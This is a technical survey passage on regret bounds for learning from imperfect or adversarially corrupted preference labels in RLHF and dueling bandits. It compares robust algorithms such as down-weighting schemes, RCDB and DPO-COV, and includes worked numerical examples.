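sum of eᵢ² ≤ 4 · log(N·T/δ) + 8 · (sum of Δᵢ²)

With a million candidates, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the noise term is about 129, which allows a typical error of 0.011 per pair. A constant deviation of 0.01 per round, or 10,000 in total, adds 800 and raises the typical error to 0.030. If the same total comes from 10,000 deviations close to 1, the added term is 80,000 and the typical error can reach 0.28. The fit depends on the squares of the deviations, so the same total can increase the error far more when it is concentrated in a few labels.

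The same difference carries over to regret. The eluder dimension d limits the squared errors on new pairs to about d times the bound above. If the loss in each round is proportional to the error itself, the deviations add regret of order √(d · T · sum of Δᵢ²). With d and all constants set to one, this added regret is 10,000 for the constant deviation, which equals ω, and 100,000 for the concentrated deviations, which is ten times ω.

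### Several imperfect sources

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contains the main results on deviation budgets. Training lasts K episodes (K no longer stands for the number of arms). In each episode, the learner's policy produces one trajectory, which for a language model can be a whole response, and a fixed reference policy produces another. M sources, such as annotators, experts or AI judges, each compare the two and return a label.

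An ideal oracle prefers the learner's trajectory with a probability that depends on the difference between the two trajectories' rewards, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Each source's preference probabilities may deviate from the oracle's by a total of at most ω over the K episodes, whatever policies the learner chooses. Given the pair of trajectories, the sources' labels are independent. Regret is the shortfall in the learner's probability of beating the reference policy, as judged by the ideal oracle, and includes no KL penalty.

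Shi and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret is at most of order

√(K/M) + ω

This form omits logarithms and the dimension of the problem. If the reward is linear in d features and the learner knows how its environment responds to actions, the full bound is d·√(K/M) + d·ω. If the learner must learn how the environment responds, the bound gains a term proportional to √K. That term doesn't shrink as M grows, because each episode yields only one new trajectory however many sources judge it. The term doesn't arise for a model that writes a single answer, because the model already knows that each token it chooses extends the text.

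They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

max( √(K/M), ω )

With a known environment, the two bounds depend on K, M and ω in the same way, because the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. The proof combines two cases. In the first, every label is accurate, but one action beats the reference only slightly more often than the others do, and the difference is too small to detect from M·K labels.

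The second case has two actions. According to the ideal oracle, one beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2, but every source answers at random. No learner can tell from the labels which action is better, so any learner picks the wrong one half the time on average and loses ω/2 in total. Regret of order ω is therefore unavoidable, even with the same small gap in every episode. With a million episodes and ω at 10,000, the better action's lead is 0.01 and the expected regret is 5,000.

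### A learner that ignores the deviations

A third result concerns a simpler learner that gives all labels equal weight and treats them as accurate. This learner is optimistic: it chooses the policy that would be best if the truth lay at the favourable end of a confidence interval around its estimate. The width of that interval, the confidence radius, allows for chance variation but not for deviations. Shi and colleagues state that in some instance its regret is at least of order

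min( ω·√K, K )

With a million episodes, one source and a budget of 100, this is 100,000, compared with 1,100 for the robust algorithm. The result applies only to a learner that leaves its radius unchanged, so it does not cover a method that uses equal weights with a suitably larger radius. The proof translates the problem into a linear bandit, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and relies on earlier papers for the harmful instance.

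For example, suppose response A beats the reference with probability 0.6 and response B with probability 0.5, and training lasts K = 1,000,000 episodes. After n labels on a response, the learner adds a radius of √(log K / (2n)) to that response's observed win rate, and it chooses the response with the higher total. If deviations make A lose its first 28 comparisons, A's total is 0 + 0.497, just below B's true win rate. The learner will then almost certainly choose B for the rest of training, which adds 0.1 to the regret per episode. The deviations add up to 28 · 0.6, or about 17, and the regret by the end of training is about 100,000.

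A larger radius prevents this. If the learner also adds 17/n to allow for a budget of 17, A's total after 28 losses is about 1.1, and the learner keeps trying A until accurate labels restore its win rate.

### Why down-weighting prevents the amplification

A larger radius alone can leave regret well above √K + ω when there are many different pairs. In the least-squares derivation, 100 deviations close to 1 add √(K·ω), which is 10,000 after a million episodes. Shi and colleagues avoid this by giving some labels less weight, an idea they adapt from He and colleagues' work on linear bandits with corrupted rewards.

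For each new pair, the algorithm takes the reward functions that are still consistent with the data and divides their squared disagreement about that pair by a measure of their disagreement about earlier pairs. If this ratio is at most 1, the label gets full weight. Otherwise, its weight is one over the square root of the ratio, so a ratio of 100 gives a weight of 0.1. This limits the influence of any one label where there is little other evidence. The weight depends on the pair and not on its label, so the weighting does not identify wrong labels.

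A simplified argument shows why this works. Let u, between 0 and 1, be the uncertainty about a new pair, and let its label have weight w = min(1, a/u) for some small threshold a. A deviation of size |Δ| then influences later estimates by at most w·u·|Δ|, and so by at most a·|Δ|. Since the deviations total at most ω, their combined influence is at most a·ω. If a is 1/ω, this bound is 1, about the size of the effect of chance variation.

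This protection slows learning about unfamiliar pairs. With ω at 100, a label on a pair with an uncertainty of 0.5 has a weight of 0.02. The eluder argument limits the sum of w·u² over all episodes to about d. In the down-weighted episodes, w·u² equals a·u, so their uncertainties add up to at most d/a, or d·ω. The other episodes add about √(d·K) to the regret, as they would with accurate labels. The budget now appears in a separate term instead of multiplying √K.

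### What additional sources can remove

Averaging M labels on the same pair divides the variance of the noise by M, but the deviation of the average label is the average of the sources' deviations, which need not be smaller. The deviations cancel if half of the judges favour long answers by 0.01 and the other half favour short ones by 0.01, but if all of them favour long answers by 0.01, the average label also deviates by 0.01.

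The table shows the two terms of the upper bound for a million episodes and a constant shared deviation of 0.01, with all constants set to one.

| Sources | Noise, √(K/M) | Deviations, ω | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 500 | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |

Collecting a hundred times as many labels lowers the total by only 8 per cent. Adding sources helps substantially only while ω is below √(K/M). Over a million episodes, the average deviation must therefore be below 0.001 with one source and below 0.0001 with 100 sources. A constant deviation of 0.01 adds up to more than the noise from a single source after 10,000 episodes.

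Developers would struggle to confirm that their labels are this accurate. Even if the deviation were the same on every pair, they would need about a million trusted labels to measure it to within 0.001.

### Whether a small linear regret counts as failure

If a deviation of 0.01 persists, every further million episodes can add 10,000 to the regret. Regret is then linear in K, and the average shortfall settles at about 0.01 instead of approaching zero, so the learner fails the usual criterion of sublinear regret. Shi and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee sublinear regret unless the average deviation shrinks to zero.

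A developer may reasonably accept this outcome, because the linear growth of regret matters less than the size of the constant. The policy beats the reference one percentage point less often than the best policy would, and measuring a win rate to that precision takes about 10,000 comparisons.

With a KL penalty, the constant can be much smaller. In the earlier example, with rewards of 2 and 0 and β at 1, suppose the better response is labelled as preferred with probability 0.87 instead of 0.88. The resulting policy falls short by about 0.0005 per round, or about 470 over a million rounds. The loss here depends on the square of the error, so a constant deviation of 0.01 causes a much smaller loss than one would expect from ω.

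But an average shortfall of 0.01 can still be harmful. The same budget would allow a judge to give the wrong label to every question about drug doses, if such questions make up 1 per cent of prompts. The average shortfall would still be at most about 0.01, yet the policy would learn the wrong answer to nearly all of those questions. A developer who relies on a small average should also check regret separately for important kinds of prompt.

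Actual deviations may also be much larger than 0.01. The smaller of the two preference models that Ye and colleagues trained must disagree with the larger on at least 14 per cent of reasoning pairs. If the larger model is the target and each model always gives the same label to a given pair, using the smaller one as the judge requires a budget of at least 140,000 for every million labels on reasoning pairs.

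### What the ideal oracle stands for

The size of ω depends on the choice of target, and the labels don't determine that choice. In the earlier pool, where 60 per cent of annotators prefer A by 2 and 40 per cent prefer B by 10, a random annotator's label favours A with probability 0.53. If the target is the population preference, the deviation is zero. If the target is a Bradley-Terry judge whose rewards are the annotators' averages, it prefers A with probability 0.06, and the deviation is 0.47 per label. Over a million labels on such pairs, the deviations then add up to 470,000, and the regret bound is of little use.

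The budget can also be too pessimistic. Suppose three annotators from the majority and two from the minority judge every pair, and the target is the population preference. Majority annotators choose A with probability 0.88 and minority annotators almost never do, so each annotator deviates from the target of 0.53 by at least 0.35. The average of the five labels still has the right expected value. Shi and colleagues limit each source's deviations separately, so their theorem would require a budget of more than half a million for a million such pairs. But their analysis of the fit uses only the deviation of the average label, which is zero here.

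Assuming one ideal oracle makes sense for questions with a correct answer, where a source that deviates is wrong, but less sense for the choice between a gold and a silver necklace. Treating one group's preferences as imperfect feedback in that choice means deciding that another group's are right. Shi and colleagues accept that disagreement often reflects real differences in preferences, and leave the case of several legitimate targets to future work.

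### Flipped and delayed labels

Other papers limit the number of wrong labels instead of the total deviation in label probabilities. The two limits are closely related because an adversary who sees the true label can change its probability by 0.01 by flipping the label in 1 per cent of cases. About ω flips can therefore reproduce any set of deviations with total ω.

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study such an adversary, who sees both the chosen pair and the true label and may flip up to C labels in total. The reward is linear in d known features. Their algorithm, RCDB, also gives less weight to labels on uncertain pairs, and its regret is of order

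d·√T/κ + d·C/κ

where κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into probabilities. If the strongest preference is 99 per cent, 1/κ is about 100, so each flip can add about 100·d to the bound. A second version for the logistic function removes κ from the term with √T but not from the cost of flips. Di and colleagues also prove a lower bound that nearly matches the first algorithm's rate in d, T and C. In their experiments, RCDB did better than other dueling bandit algorithms under several kinds of attack.

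According to their survey of earlier work, the first regret bound for ordinary bandits with corrupted rewards, from 2018, multiplied C by √T, as did a 2021 bound for linear contextual bandits. Later algorithms achieved additive bounds in both settings, with C and √T in separate terms.

*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) gives an even simpler result for a short list of arms. It assumes a fixed preference table with a Condorcet winner and lets an adversary change outcomes by a total of C. This total covers all comparisons that involve the winner, including those the learner did not choose. The changes add 2C to the regret bound. With ten arms, nine of which lose to the winner by a margin of 0.1, the bound after a million rounds is about 6,100 + 2C.

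The algorithm was tested on artificial preference tables with ten arms, and 20 or 40 per cent of labels were flipped at random. It had the lowest regret of the five algorithms compared, though all five did worse than with accurate labels. These experiments did not test the theorem, because 2C would be at least 400,000 after a million rounds. Random flips, like the tired annotator's errors, do little lasting harm because they leave the same arm ranked first.

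*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) also allows labels to arrive late, and an adversary may flip up to C of them. The learner sees some relevant features only after it has chosen, as when a customer learns the temperature of a meal on delivery. The regret is of order d·(√T + C + D), where D is the average delay if delays are random, and the square root of the total delay if an adversary chooses them. If a million labels each arrive 100 rounds late on average, D is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. The learner doesn't need to know which kind of delay it faces.

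### Corruption-robust online DPO

The methods above choose from lists of options with known features. DPO-COV, from *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), modifies direct preference optimization, so it applies directly to language models. It adds a separate shift ξᵢ for each label i to the reward gap inside the Bradley-Terry formula. It estimates the shifts together with the policy, and adds λ·|ξᵢ| to the loss so that most shifts stay at zero. It also penalizes long answers and, in the online version, rewards exploration.

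The shifts limit how strongly a surprising label can influence the fit. Under the ordinary loss, a label's influence on the fitted gap grows as the fit disagrees with it more, up to a limit of 1. In DPO-COV, the influence stops growing at λ. If λ is 0.7, it reaches that limit when the preferred response's fitted reward is about 0.85 below the other's.

In the online version, the expected shortfall of a policy picked at random from those produced during training is of order

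√( G · (log N + S) / T )

where S is the sum of |ξᵢ|, G measures how hard it is to cover the possible responses, and the formula omits a factor exponential in the range of the rewards. Over T rounds, S therefore contributes √(G·T·S). This is the amplified form, as in the least-squares derivation with concentrated deviations. With S at 10,000 and T at a million, it gives a shortfall of 0.1 per round before constants.

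The guarantee does not show that the correction helps, because the theorem's conditions make every estimated shift zero. The theorem requires λ to be at least σ(R), where R is the range of the rewards. By the paper's formula, an estimated shift is nonzero only if the preferred response trails the other in reward by more than log(λ/(1−λ)). That threshold is at least R for every λ the theorem allows, and no candidate reward function permits a gap larger than R. The theorem therefore describes a fit without the correction. The experiments use λ = 0.7, which satisfies the condition only if no response can beat another more than 70 per cent of the time.

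In the main experiment, which was offline, Chen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a public preference data set and compared its answers with those of a version of GPT-4, adjusting for length.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Model before preference training | 4.92% |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.29% |
| Correction for wrong labels only | 7.04% |
| Length penalty only | 7.30% |
| DPO-COV with all three components | 7.61% |

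The correction alone gained 0.75 percentage points over ordinary DPO, with no margin of error given. Nobody knows how many labels in the data set are wrong, so the gain may have another cause, such as milder training on difficult pairs. Chen and colleagues say that experiments also support the online version.

### Protection against every nearby oracle

Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, limit the deviation on each pair but not the total. They assume that the ideal probability lies within ρ of the labels' probability on every pair, so with ρ at 0.075, the deviations could add up to 75,000 over a million rounds. They look for the policy with the lowest worst-case loss, using pairs that come from the current policy, as in online learning.

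If the policy implies a reward gap g, the losses for the two possible labels differ by |g|. Changing the label's probability by ρ therefore adds at most ρ·|g| to the expected loss. The robust objective assumes this worst case, so it equals the ordinary loss plus ρ times the average |g|.

For a fixed set of pairs, this penalty moves each fitted probability towards one half by ρ, stopping at one half. If ρ is 0.075, a preference of 0.70 becomes 0.625, and one of 0.55 becomes 0.5. In online learning, the penalty also affects which pairs the policy produces, and this makes the objective harder to minimize. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets close to a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer reduce the robust loss, but they do not bound regret.

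The main experiment used 12 candidate responses per prompt and a policy with seven parameters, not a language model. The labels were biased by up to 0.075 towards responses with a certain style. Under the worst-case oracle, the robust policy had a loss of 0.6932 and the ordinary one 0.6960. Under the ideal oracle, the robust policy did slightly worse, with a loss of 0.6931 against 0.6923.

A policy identical to the reference model has a loss of log 2, or 0.6931, under any oracle. The robust policy's average log-ratio gap was only 0.0025, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary policy. Labels that deviated from the target had little effect on the robust policy because it had learned almost nothing from any of the labels. The ordinary policy had not learned much either, so a setting with stronger preferences would be a better test.

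### Which methods need the size of the error in advance

The table omits logarithmic factors.

| Source | Errors permitted | Cost of the errors | Limit needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Probabilities deviate by a total of ω per source | d·ω, with a known environment | Yes |
| Di and colleagues | C flipped labels | d·C/κ | Yes, or a guess |
| Saha and Gaillard | Outcomes change by a total of C | 2C | No |
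| Oh | C flipped labels, and delays | d·(C + D) | Yes, for both |
| Chen and colleagues | Reward gaps shift by a total of S | √(G·T·S) | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Every probability deviates by up to ρ | No regret bound | Yes, chosen on validation data |

Saha and Gaillard's algorithm does not need to know C or a limit on it, because it has low regret for any sequence of preferences, including the corrupted one it observes. Replacing the corrupted outcomes with the true ones changes that regret by at most C. However, the algorithm keeps a separate weight for each arm, which is impossible when the arms are all the responses a language model can give.

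Most of the other methods use the limit to set their weights, confidence radius or exploration, and their guarantees no longer apply if the true total is higher. When the limit ω is unknown, Shi and colleagues suggest a default of √(K/M), where K is the number of episodes and M is the number of sources. For one source and a million episodes, the default is 1,000. A constant deviation of 0.01 per episode would total 10,000, ten times that default.
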